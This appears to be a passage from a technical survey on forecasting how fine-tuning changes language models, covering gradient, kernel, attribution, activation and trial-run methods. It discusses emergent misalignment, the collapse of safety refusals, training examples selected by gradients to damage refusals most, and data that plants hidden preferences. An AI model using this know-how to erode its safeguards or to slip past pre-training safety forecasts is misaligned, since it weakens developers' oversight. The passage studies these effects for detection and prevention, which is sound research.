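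They also found that spillover could grow as the second group moved farther from the training examples. This is partly because they made the group more distant by increasing the spread of its inputs. In a linear model, the output gradient is the input itself, so the outputs for larger inputs automatically change more. Still, the experiment shows that distance from the training data does not by itself prevent spillover.

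Awasthi and colleagues offer the theorem as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, but they did not test it on language models. The theorem assumes squared error and far fewer training outputs than weights, and insecure-code training may not meet the second condition. With 100 tokens per answer and a score for each of 100,000 possible tokens, 6,000 examples give 60 billion outputs, more than the 32 billion weights in the larger Qwen model. The guarantee also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ is the smallest change over all available directions and a larger dataset adds more directions.

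The theorem also gives only the size of the change. Training on secure code and training on insecure code could change a model's answers to ethics questions by the same amount, even if one made the answers kinder and the other made them malicious. Telling these apart requires an inner product with the gradient of a particular behaviour, so someone still has to think of that behaviour before training.

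## How accurate is the forecast once the weights have moved?

Fine-tuning moves the weights over hundreds or thousands of steps, but a forecast uses only gradients from before the run or from a short warmup. The two-weight model f(x) = a·b·x shows how the error grows as the weights move farther. It starts at a = b = 1 and trains on x = 1, y = 2, with x = 2, y = 4 as the target example. For a step of 0.1, the one-step forecast of the change in target loss was about 6% too large. For a step of 0.5, the forecast is −0.5 × 8 = −4, which is impossible because the target loss starts at 2 and half a squared error can't fall below zero.

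### Linearising the loss or the output

The one-step formula treats the loss as a linear function of the weights. An alternative is to treat the model's output as linear and put the forecast output into the exact loss formula. The step of 0.5 on the training example moves both weights by 0.5, and the target's output gradient is (2, 2), so the output should rise by 1 + 1, from 2 to 4. Since 4 is the right answer, the loss should fall from 2 to zero, a change of −2. In fact, a·b becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the output is 4.5. The loss is then 0.125, a change of −1.875.

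The original forecast of −4 was therefore wrong by 2.125. Of that error, 2 comes from the curvature of the loss, which flattens as the output approaches the right answer. The remaining 0.125 comes from the output gradient, which drifts from (2, 2) to (3, 3) as the weights move.

The same problem occurs with the loss in language models. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, so training can lower it by at most that much, but a linearised loss keeps falling as long as the weights keep moving. Linearising the output instead avoids this error and leaves only the error from drift in the output gradients, which is small in the lazy regime.

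### Why two copies of an example do not help twice

Gradient scores add up across examples, so two identical examples count twice as much as one. Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation of LESS, since a second copy is unlikely to improve the model as much as the first. The table shows what happens when the two-weight model takes one or two steps on the same training example.

| Training | Forecast, loss linearised | Forecast, output linearised | Actual |
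|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.72 | −0.75 |
| Two steps of 0.1 | −1.60 | −1.18 | −1.30 |
| One step of 0.5 | −4.00 | −2.00 | −1.88 |
| Two steps of 0.5 | −8.00 | −2.00 | −1.85 |

With steps of 0.1, the second copy lowers the loss by 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the first. With steps of 0.5, the second copy slightly raises the loss, because the first step overshoots the right answer and the second goes too far back. The linearised output reproduces most of this. It keeps the output gradients fixed but updates the error after each step, so an example the model has already learned has little further effect.

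The same thing happens to a lesser degree with examples that are merely related. Suppose a model takes one step on each of two examples with gradients g₁ and g₂, and the target's gradient is g′. To second order, the change in target loss is the sum of the two separate changes plus an interaction:

η² × (⟨g′, H₂g₁⟩ + ⟨g₁, H′g₂⟩)

Here H₂ and H′ are the Hessians of the loss on the second example and on the target. Their terms account for how the step on the first example changes the second example's gradient and the target's gradient, respectively. For two copies of the training example and steps of 0.01, the formula predicts an interaction of 0.0016, and the actual value is 0.0017. The positive sign means that the two copies help less than their separate effects suggest.

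Each example's own contribution is proportional to the learning rate η, while each interaction between examples is proportional to η². But every new example interacts with all the earlier ones, so the number of interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Interactions that were negligible within one batch can therefore dominate a long run, especially if the data consists of top-ranked examples, many of which resemble one another.

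Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, found that the effects of whole datasets aren't additive either. They divided the Alpaca data into 38 tasks by the verb in the instruction, such as "edit" or "describe", and fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on various combinations. For the task "arrange", the loss began to rise once they added more than one other task to the training data.

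They also compared gradients for every pair of tasks. The cosine between the two tasks' average gradients had a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after training on both. This is discouraging for comparing datasets by their average gradients, but the test was harsh. From their description, they used the final loss rather than the improvement, so a hard task would have a high loss whichever task it was paired with.

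### Measuring the error against the distance moved

Li and colleagues then used gradients in a different way, in a method called GradEx. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the tasks together.
2. At the resulting weights, record the output and the output gradient for every example, and compress the gradients by random projection.
3. For any combination of tasks, fit a logistic regression that uses the compressed gradients as features. This finds the change in weights that would minimise the loss if the output were exactly linear.
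4. Use those weights to estimate the loss on the target task.

Step 3 takes seconds on an ordinary processor. It also avoids the additivity problem because the regression minimises an average loss, so duplicating every example does not change the answer.

The forecast depends on the output being nearly linear in the weights over the distance that fine-tuning moves them. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned models on random combinations of tasks and compared the real outputs with the linear approximation. They measured distance as the length of the change in weights divided by the length of the original weight vector. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the output for four of their twelve models. They report squared errors, so the table gives the square roots (a reported 0.0004 is an error of 2%).

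| Distance moved | GPT-2 | TinyLlama-1.1B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.10% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.15% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.20% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 2.2% |

When the weights had moved by 0.25%, the error was between 6% and 8% for all twelve models except Llama-3-8B. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, moved them by up to about 0.25% on average, and LoRA moved them by up to 0.19%. Full fine-tuning can therefore reach roughly the distance at which the approximation starts to get much worse.

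These percentages also make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because they give the error relative to the output rather than to the change from fine-tuning, which is what a forecaster cares about. If the output is 10 and fine-tuning changes it by 0.5, a 2% error is 0.2, or 40% of the change.

The paper's headline figure of 1% is instead the gap between GradEx's estimates and the real performance of models fine-tuned on the same combinations of tasks. It therefore covers the whole procedure, including the prediction of where the weights will end up, but it too is relative to the loss itself. GradEx also starts from a model already trained on all the candidate data, which is much more than a warmup run, so its forecasts for subsets draw on the results of training on the full set.

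The same group removed that requirement a year later in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They took the gradients from the base model and fine-tuned only adapters, which are small sets of added weights such as LoRA. The table shows how far four kinds of adapter moved from their starting point, as a share of the length of the whole model's weight vector. QLoRA and QAdapter are versions that save memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision.

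| Method | Llama 3, 1B | Llama 3, 3B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| QLoRA | 0.18% | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| Adapter | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| QAdapter | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.07% |

The error in the output was below 1% for LoRA and ordinary adapters in models with up to 34 billion weights, and below 3% for the low-precision versions. QLoRA moved the 8B model no further than LoRA did, so distance alone may not determine the error. The distances are small partly because the denominator includes billions of frozen weights.

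Li and colleagues estimated the losses of the fine-tuned models to within 5%, using about a hundredth of the computation of real fine-tuning. Their estimates are closer to true forecasts than GradEx's because they require no training run on the candidate data. But all ten tasks were classification tasks, in which the model picks from a few possible answers. A chat model's answer contains hundreds of tokens, and an error in an early one can change the rest.

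### When the starting kernel describes fine-tuning

A linear approximation can follow the outputs closely given the final weights, but a forecaster has to predict where training will go from the gradients at the start. Malladi and colleagues tested both the approximation and the prediction. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They also solved each task without fine-tuning, using a regression based only on the kernel computed at the pretrained weights.

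Kernel regression performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, but training itself consistently followed the kernel approximation on only 8. These counts can differ because two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways. On SST-2, which tests judging the sentiment of film reviews, fine-tuning with 16 examples per label reached 89.0% accuracy and kernel regression reached 88.3%. On TREC, which tests sorting questions by type, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and kernel regression only 56.0%.

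Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that the count of eight depends on thresholds they chose by hand. They counted the output as linear if the linear approximation achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A forecast that misses up to half of the improvement may still be good enough for ranking, but it estimates its size poorly.

The wording of the task made a large difference to how well the kernel matched fine-tuning. For sentiment, the prompt can add "It was" to a review and have the model choose between "great" and "terrible", which is close to what it did in pretraining. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with prompts, it trailed by up to 16 without them. They suggest that a poor prompt forces the model to change more during fine-tuning. Consistent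 with this, they prove that in the limit of very wide networks, training follows the starting kernel if the pretrained model can already solve the task when suitably prompted.

News classification (AG News) was an exception. The kernel solved the task, so small changes to the weights were enough, but fine-tuning with Adam did not follow the kernel. The researchers suggest this happened because their search over learning rates had picked a larger one, which gave the best accuracy. Tuning a run for performance may therefore make it harder to forecast, much as Chizat and colleagues' results on image recognition suggested.

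Malladi and colleagues also show when gradients of the untrained LoRA matrices can replace full gradients. One matrix in each pair starts at zero and the other is random, so the initial LoRA gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. With a large enough rank, the projection nearly preserves the inner products between full gradients. The researchers consider this result meaningful only when full fine-tuning follows the kernel, because both matrices soon change and the weights then depend on their product, like a·b in the two-weight model.

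It is unclear how far this applies to chat data. Xia and colleagues explain that checking the kernel directly would be infeasible because it needs separate entries for each of about 32,000 possible tokens at every position in every answer. They add that the loss gradients used in LESS can change substantially even if the output gradients stay fixed, because loss gradients also depend on the model's error.

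### Gradients before and after a warmup run

LESS provides an indirect test on instruction data. Xia and colleagues used gradients measured at different points in training to select 5% of their pool each time, then trained Llama-2-7B on each selection. If the gradients barely changed during training, the choice of measurement point would make little difference.

| Gradients measured on | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
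|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, untouched | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, untouched | 47.9 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 46.2 |
| One warmup checkpoint | 48.2 | 54.9 | 40.2 | 47.8 |
| Four checkpoints, warmup on 5% of the pool | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| Four checkpoints, warmup on 25% | 51.3 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| Four checkpoints, warmup on 100% | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

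Selecting data with gradients from the untouched model beat random selection by only 0.2 points. Warming up the model on 5% of the pool raised the gain to 3.3 points, and warming it up on the whole pool added only another 1.2. Xia and colleagues infer that the gradients change a lot at the start of instruction tuning and much less afterwards.

However, the comparison changes more than the point of measurement. The untouched models came without Adam's running averages, so their scores used plain gradients. In a separate test, after a warmup on the whole pool, correcting for Adam added 0.8 points. If the correction adds about as much elsewhere, it explains roughly a quarter of the 3.1-point gap between the untouched model and the standard method. The number of checkpoints also matters. A single warmup checkpoint beat the untouched model by only 1.6 points, and the missing correction could account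 for half of that.

The warmup run may also help by teaching the model the format of the data. A base model has had little practice at answering instructions, so much of its gradient on any instruction example may come from learning to answer at all. That would make examples for different skills look alike. The chat model could already answer instructions and did no better, but it had been trained on other data with its own format. Xia and colleagues suggest that the cause is either a mismatch between the data and what the model had seen or the details of how training proceeds, but they leave the question open.

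Warmup on the whole pool gave the best selection, but it defeats much of the purpose, because anyone who has trained on all the candidates for four epochs already has a finished model and knows how it behaves.

He et al. measured gradients on a chat model before fine-tuning it and still found the most damaging examples in Alpaca. They fine-tuned on 100 examples instead of about 13,500, so the gradients had far fewer steps in which to change. Their two-sided score may also have cancelled out the format that harmful answers and refusals share. But in Reddy et al.'s experiments with insecure code, gradients from before fine-tuning performed close to chance.

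### How safety can erode without first-order overlap

In the cases so far, drift in the gradients has made forecasts too large or put examples in the wrong order. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning damages the model even though the forecast is zero.

They assume that before fine-tuning, the model already gives safe answers exactly the probabilities its developers want. The loss on those answers is then at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. The inner product of that gradient with the gradient of any training example is therefore also zero, which means that, to first order, fine-tuning on any dataset leaves safety unchanged.

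To second order, the loss on safe answers rises by ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to movement in each direction. They then define three conditions that together lead to damage:

- Only a few directions have large values in F, so safety depends on a small part of the weight space.
- The fine-tuning gradient at the start has almost no component in those directions.
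- As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards them because of the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

If training is continuous and g is the starting gradient, the weights after time t have moved by

−t × g + (t²/2) × Hg + smaller terms

where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The term with t has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the term with t² can have a large one. Since the loss on safe answers grows with the square of the movement in those directions, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by 16.

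For example, suppose a model has two weights, u, which matters for the new task, and s, which matters for safety. Both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −u − u·s, and the safety loss is 50s². At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so training moves only u. But as soon as u is positive, the gradient for s is −u, so s starts to grow too. The safety loss is about 0.0013 at t = 0.1, 0.020 at t = 0.2 and 0.33 at t = 0.4. A forecast from the starting gradients would be zero at all three times.

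This could explain why refusals sometimes seem to hold for a while and then fail quickly. But the theorem covers only the early part of training, and the damage is inevitable only if the third condition holds. Springer and colleagues describe that condition as prohibitive to compute and did not measure it in a language model. The term Hg is easier to compute than the full Hessian, since one can approximate it by taking a small step and measuring how the gradient changes. A warmup run also captures part of this change, because the gradients are measured after the weights have started to move.

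The assumption that first-order effects on refusals are zero is also stronger than the evidence supports. If it were true, He and colleagues could not have ranked examples by those effects. Their score compares harmful answers with refusals, and the gradient of that difference is not zero in a real chat model. First-order and second-order effects can both contribute, and second-order effects matter more as the run gets longer. Guo and colleagues also use curvature to explain why even random examples weaken refusals.

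Springer and colleagues tested something narrower than the theory. They fine-tuned two models on seven datasets and computed ΔᵀFΔ for each from the actual change in the weights. The score is an attribution because it requires a finished run, but computing it doesn't require asking the model any harmful questions. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, but with LoRA there was no clear relation.

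One informative failure was a dataset of 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' gradient method. The table gives the average harmfulness of the models' replies, which Gemini 2.5 Flash rated from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
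| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradients | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

When all weights were trained, the examples chosen by the first-order gradient ranking did much more damage than random ones, especially to Llama. The second-order curvature score did not clearly separate these examples from harmless datasets, even though it had the advantage of using the final weights. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from random projection or the variety of topics in Alpaca may be the cause. With LoRA, the chosen examples did no more damage to Llama than random ones did, so the gradient ranking also has limits.

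### Linearising in the data instead of the weights

All these approximations follow the weights away from their starting point. Another approach starts from a finished run and estimates how its result would change if the training data were slightly different. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a data weight in the loss, which is 1 if the run uses the example normally and 0 if it leaves the example out. The final loss on a target example is a function of these data weights, and its derivative with respect to each weight shows how much that training example mattered. Adding up the derivatives for a set of examples and reversing the sign estimates how removing them would change the target loss.

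The computation runs through training in reverse. With plain gradient steps, it works like this:

1. Let D be the gradient of the target loss at the final weights.
2. For the last step, compute −η⟨D, ∇ℓ(z)⟩ for each example z in the batch, with the gradient taken at the weights before that step. This is the derivative for that use of z.
3. Replace D with D − ηHD, where H is the Hessian of the batch loss at those weights.
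4. Repeat for the step before, until reaching the start, and add up the derivatives for each example.

The formula in point 2 is an inner product. TracIn also takes inner products during training, but uses the target's gradient at each checkpoint. MAGIC takes the target's gradient at the end of training and propagates it back through the later steps, so it accounts for how those steps amplify or undo the effect of an earlier one.

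In the two-weight model, suppose the step of 0.5 comes from a batch of 100 copies of the training example. The final target gradient is (1.5, 1.5) and the training gradient is (−1, −1), so the derivative for the whole batch is −0.5 × (−3) = 1.5, or 0.015 per copy. The derivative is positive because the step overshot, so slightly less training would have been better.

| Copies removed | Forecast change in target loss | Actual change |
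|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.015 | −0.0145 |
| 5 | −0.075 | −0.063 |
| 20 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 100 | −1.50 | +1.88 |

The forecast is almost exact for removing one copy, more than double the actual effect for removing 20, and has the wrong sign for removing all 100. Removing all 100 returns the model to its starting point, so the weights move as far as they did during fine-tuning.

Real models behaved similarly. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the models, and compared the resulting losses with MAGIC's predictions. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on instruction data. Two established attribution methods, TRAK and an influence function with an approximate Hessian (EK-FAC), did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were also the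 right size, whereas those of the other two methods were wrong by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose to 20%.

These results narrow down why forecasts fail. The outcome of fine-tuning can respond almost linearly to small changes in the data, even after the weights have moved a long way, so a linear approximation works well around a complete run. A forecast made before training has no such run to start from, and it must cover the step from no training to training on thousands of examples, which is a very large change in the data.

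MAGIC is accurate, but computing its derivatives takes three to five times as long as training the model, and each target needs its own computation. The average loss over a target set needs only one, because the average is a single number. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses the same approximation and explores ways to handle many targets at once.

The method also requires training to be smooth: a small change in the data weights must cause only a small change in the derivatives. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps. The warmup run in LESS is about as long, and both results suggest that the earliest steps are the hardest to approximate.

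Finally, the comparisons changed only the data and held everything else fixed, including the order of the examples and the random starting values. A forecaster usually can't do this. A forecast's expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcome across random seeds. Analyzing the data can't reduce that variance. When results vary with the seed as much as they did in Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, even a perfect forecast of the average would miss some runs by several points.

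## Do activations or short trial runs forecast better?

Gradients show how training would start to change a model, but computing them takes a backward pass for every example, and they can go out of date soon after training begins. Researchers have tried two main alternatives. One uses the model's activations, or hidden states, which take only a forward pass to compute. The other starts the training and extrapolates from about the first hundred steps.

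### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that one can extract it automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations for answers that show the trait and the average for answers that do not.

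Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, also used them to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give their score, the projection difference, as

score(z) = ⟨v, a(x, y) − a(x, y′)⟩

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt in the training example, y is the answer in the dataset, and y′ is the answer the model gives before fine-tuning. The function a gives the activation at one layer. Suppose the persona vector is (0, 1) and the activations are (3, 0.9) for the dataset's answer and (2, 0.4) for the model's own answer. The score is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so training on the example should strengthen the trait.

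The score is zero if the model's own answers already match those in the dataset, however strongly they show the trait. This is consistent with Fraser and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers did little damage to its safety.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between projections of training data and later changes in behaviour. A correlation like this is enough to rank datasets, but not to predict the size of a change.

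Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is a rough approximation to a gradient score. A gradient step on z changes the strength of the trait on a test prompt roughly in proportion to

−⟨v, M∇ₐℓ(z)⟩

where ∇ₐℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and M is a kernel, like the neural tangent kernel but for activations instead of outputs. They replace M with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that an example shifts the activations in the same way on every prompt. They then replace the gradient with the difference between the two answers' activations, on the grounds that training moves the model from its own answer towards the dataset's. This second step is a plausibility argument, not a proof. The first one discards all information about how the training example and the test prompt are related.

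### Adding a dataset's average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, set out to predict unintended behaviour before training, a task they call Data2Behavior. Their method, MDF, needs no trait vector:

1. Run the original model on the candidate data and record the activations at the last token of each example.
2. Average them over the examples, giving one vector per layer.
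3. Ask the model test questions while adding α times this average to its activations at every layer.
4. Count how many answers show the behaviour.

The forecast is a rate of behaviour, so the investigator doesn't have to convert a change in loss into a change in behaviour. They still have to choose the questions, but they don't necessarily have to specify the answers in advance. For example, asking about favourite animals could reveal a growing preference for pandas that nobody had thought to look for.

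The researchers tested this on training data that shifts a model's preferences, after removing examples that visibly referred to the preferred thing. The table shows the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the preferred thing.

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | MDF forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
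| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but is only about a seventh of the size of the actual change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The preference for New York also collapsed, to 0.8%, after fine-tuning on ordinary data, so fine-tuning in general probably caused the collapse. MDF represents what is in the data, so it could not have detected this effect.

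The scaling factor α is another difficulty. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. Someone forecasting a new run could not choose the value this way. In the Reagan experiment, a factor of 2 gave forecasts of around 20%, and at 3 the text began to break down into repetitive nonsense, so raising the factor could not have produced a forecast near 98%.

They also forecast the share of unsafe answers, which was 40.75% before fine-tuning.

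| Training data | MDF forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 4.2. MDF correctly ordered the two instruction datasets and the two code datasets within each pair, but it wrongly ranked both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets. With a factor of 1 instead of 2, the instruction forecasts would have been 43.25% and 46.90%, much closer to the real figures. Insecure code did no more damage than secure code here, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasting emergent misalignment.

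MDF took between a tenth and about a quarter as much processor time as LoRA fine-tuning. It also needs little data, since four Reagan examples gave nearly the same forecast as 256.

### Forecasting changes in values

In 2026, researchers also tried to forecast how fine-tuning would reorder a list of 265 values, mainly in Olmo-3-7B. They represented each value as a vector, estimated the average push each dataset would give the model, and predicted that the values most aligned with this push would rise most. They estimated the push in three ways: from gradients of the loss with respect to activations, differences in activations, and text embeddings from a separate model.

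The rank correlations between predicted and actual changes were mostly positive. Activations gave the most consistent results. They worked better than embeddings for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but worse for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on single answers. But embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code that shifted safety-related values, while predictions from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes.

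Much of this success may come from predicting a single change in how inclined the model was to refuse, since many of the values rose and fell with it. The forecast also failed on a preference dataset in which the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. The model became less safe because even the preferred answers were less safe than the ones it gave before training.

The study also argues for researching prediction separately from attribution. Attribution ranks the training examples, and some example always comes first, even if the dataset as a whole has the opposite effect. Suppose ten examples strongly encourage compliance and 990 mildly encourage refusal. An attribution method can find the ten, but finding them does not explain why they outweighed the 990. A forecast has to weigh the two groups against each other to get even the direction of the change right.

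### Resemblance to the safety training data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* studies the data that originally taught the model to refuse. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on general conversations mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose safety examples that were similar to the later fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it, or random, measuring similarity by the model's activations at the last token. After fine-tuning, the models trained on similar safety data were easier to break, with attack success rates up to 10.33% higher than those trained on dissimilar data. The researchers suggest that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples are fragile when later training covers the same range.

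This comparison requires the original safety data, which developers rarely publish. It is therefore more useful to a company choosing which of its own models to offer for fine-tuning than to an outside customer.

The apparent conflict between this result and the two-sided score of He and colleagues, which counts similarity to refusals as protection, may arise because their score compares gradients rather than activations. Training on an example whose activations resemble those of the safety data could still make the model less likely to refuse.

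The same researchers also grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters by activations and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. The fine-tuned model's harmfulness score was 56.3%, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on examples picked by He and colleagues' representation matching. Clustering needs no harmful answers for comparison, but the researchers picked the list cluster after earlier work had linked lists to weaker refusals.

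### A hundred steps of training

With a trial run, you can measure real training instead of approximating it. Luo and colleagues fitted a set of decision trees to earlier runs to predict test scores. The trees use 14 statistics of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and ten measurements from a 100-step trial, such as how steadily the loss falls and how large the gradients are.

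The table compares predictors of the MMLU scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning. The error is the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Predictor | Error | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating the trial run's validation loss | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset statistics only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial measurements only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Speed at which the trial loss falls | 3.33 | 67.5% |
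| Results from smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| Dataset statistics and trial measurements | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Combining the two gives less than half the error of either alone. Lengthening the trial from 100 to 200 steps raised the share of predictions within two points only from 82.5% to 82.8%.

An error of 1.47 points is small partly because the runs' scores varied so much. The reported errors and shares of variance explained imply a standard deviation of about 17 points. Some runs had failed badly. One scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and reached 48.7% after the researchers lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser and cleaned the data. Spotting such failures is useful but easier than choosing between two good datasets.

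The predictor selects successful runs less reliably when the threshold for success is higher. When success means a score of at least 55%, it selects 36.1% of the runs, including 94.5% of the successes, and almost every selected run succeeds. At a threshold of 70%, only 2.9% of runs succeed. The predictor selects 8.8% of the runs, including 84% of the successes, but about seven in ten of the selected runs score below 70%.

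Each trial took about eight minutes, compared with roughly three processor-hours for a full run. But the predictor also needed records from more than 1,300 finished runs, which would take about 3,900 processor-hours at that rate. A new base model needs its own records. The error was 5.02 points with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 points with 450 runs of Qwen2-0.5B.

Luo and colleagues predicted scores for knowledge, truthfulness and summarisation, not compliance with harmful requests. A model's answers to harmful questions after a short trial run might be falsely reassuring, because in the theory of Springer and colleagues, damage to safety can grow with the fourth power of training time. At that rate, a tenth of the full run would produce only a ten-thousandth of the final damage.

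### How long should a trial run be?

*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* divides the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

error after c trial steps = intrinsic limit + V(c)

The intrinsic limit is the uncertainty that would remain even after watching the whole run. V(c) is the uncertainty from seeing only c steps. For long trials in which training has settled into a stable region, V(c) shrinks no faster than K ÷ cᵅ, where K and α depend on the task and the optimiser. If V(c) follows this curve, doubling the length of the trial halves V(c) when α is 1, but reduces it by only 16% when α is 0.25.

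A trial should stop when another step would reduce the error by less than the step is worth. If each step costs λ, and γ converts that cost into units of squared error, the best length is

c = (αK ÷ γλ)^(1/(α + 1))

With K ÷ γλ equal to 10,000, this gives 100 steps when α is 1 and about 520 when α is 0.25.

Uncertainty about sentiment classification results disappeared almost immediately, so dataset statistics were nearly enough to forecast them. Results on GSM8K math problems were predictable in principle, but only after a long trial. With very noisy labels, even a long trial helped little. The success of 100-step trials on MMLU therefore may not carry over to reasoning tasks. Measuring α is also impractical for a single forecast, since the researchers used 1,500 runs per task at each trial length.

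The intrinsic limit is harder to interpret than its formula suggests. The paper attributes it partly to a mismatch between the data and the model, but a mismatch might lower the score without making it unpredictable. Someone who has watched the whole run, including the final weights, should be uncertain only about noise in the final test.

According to the decomposition, trial runs have an advantage over gradients measured before training, because a trial reveals some of the random seed's effect as long as the full run continues from it.

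### Gradients and activations on the same data

Kowal and colleagues compared persona vectors with gradient scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was bad. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, trained again, and had a language model judge how malicious or sycophantic the answers were.

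Projection scores did better than ordinary influence functions when the training data was close to the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. They were less reliable on the mathematics mistakes, where a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer sometimes failed entirely. One would expect this pattern from replacing M with the identity matrix, since the relation between examples and prompts should matter most when they are far apart.

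The best method combined the two approaches. It computes a gradient score but targets the strength of the persona vector instead of the loss on a particular answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,170 seconds with this method, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the simpler version.

The comparison slightly favours gradients because the influence functions used the fine-tuned model. The projection scores use only the original model, so only they were available before training.

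On OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations, the simplest score for ranking examples did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following result from 38 to 67 and its malice result from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples ranked safest also gave 67 for instruction-following, but 0.8 for malice. The differences in malice are small, but the result is a reason to try the fastest method first.

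Xiao and Aranguri compared activations with LESS on the preference training of OLMo 2 7B, which used 378,341 pairs of answers. The training had made the model comply with some harmful requests when they came with a harmless formatting instruction. Both methods ranked the pairs using the same 150 prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless answer. The researchers then either removed the highest-ranked pairs or switched their preferred and rejected answers, and trained again. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, which was 7.6% with the original data.

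| Change to the data | Random | LESS | Activations | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Switch 3,000 | 7.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Switch 12,000 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| Switch 30,000 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

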